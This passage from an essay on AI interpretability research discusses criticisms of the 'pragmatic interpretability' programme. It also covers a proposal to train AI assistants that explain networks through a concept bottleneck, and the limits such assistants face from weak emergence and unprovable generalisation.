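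Some critics say that the pragmatic programme will produce less understanding than its supporters expect. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and fears that researchers who have to justify each project by its likely impact will miss the most important discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that methods based on a model's internals require extra resources but have to compete with simpler methods, so the ones that survive will be those that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. In reply to the general worry, Nanda's team says that a proxy task can itself test understanding, for example by requiring a correct prediction of what a change in the prompt will do.

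### Leaving the understanding to another model

Shortly after the exchange between Nanda and Gao, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposed training AI assistants to interpret networks for people. In one version, an encoder reduces a network's activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder uses only this list to answer questions about the network's behaviour. Training rewards correct predictions, so with enough data and computing power the assistant should learn a great deal about the network. People would not need to learn all this themselves, because they could ask the assistant questions and check many of its answers by experiment.

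Using an AI assistant to study the network would remove the limit of human memory, which is central to Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from size, but it would not remove weak emergence. If there is no shortcut for deriving a network's outputs, a more intelligent reader cannot find one. The assistant also needs the activations, so someone has to run at least part of the network first. Because the assistant learns from earlier runs, its predictions may be right nearly every time on inputs like those it has seen, but they do not support a claim about all inputs. To support such a claim, the assistant would have to produce a proof that people or a simple program could check, which is possible only if such a proof exists.
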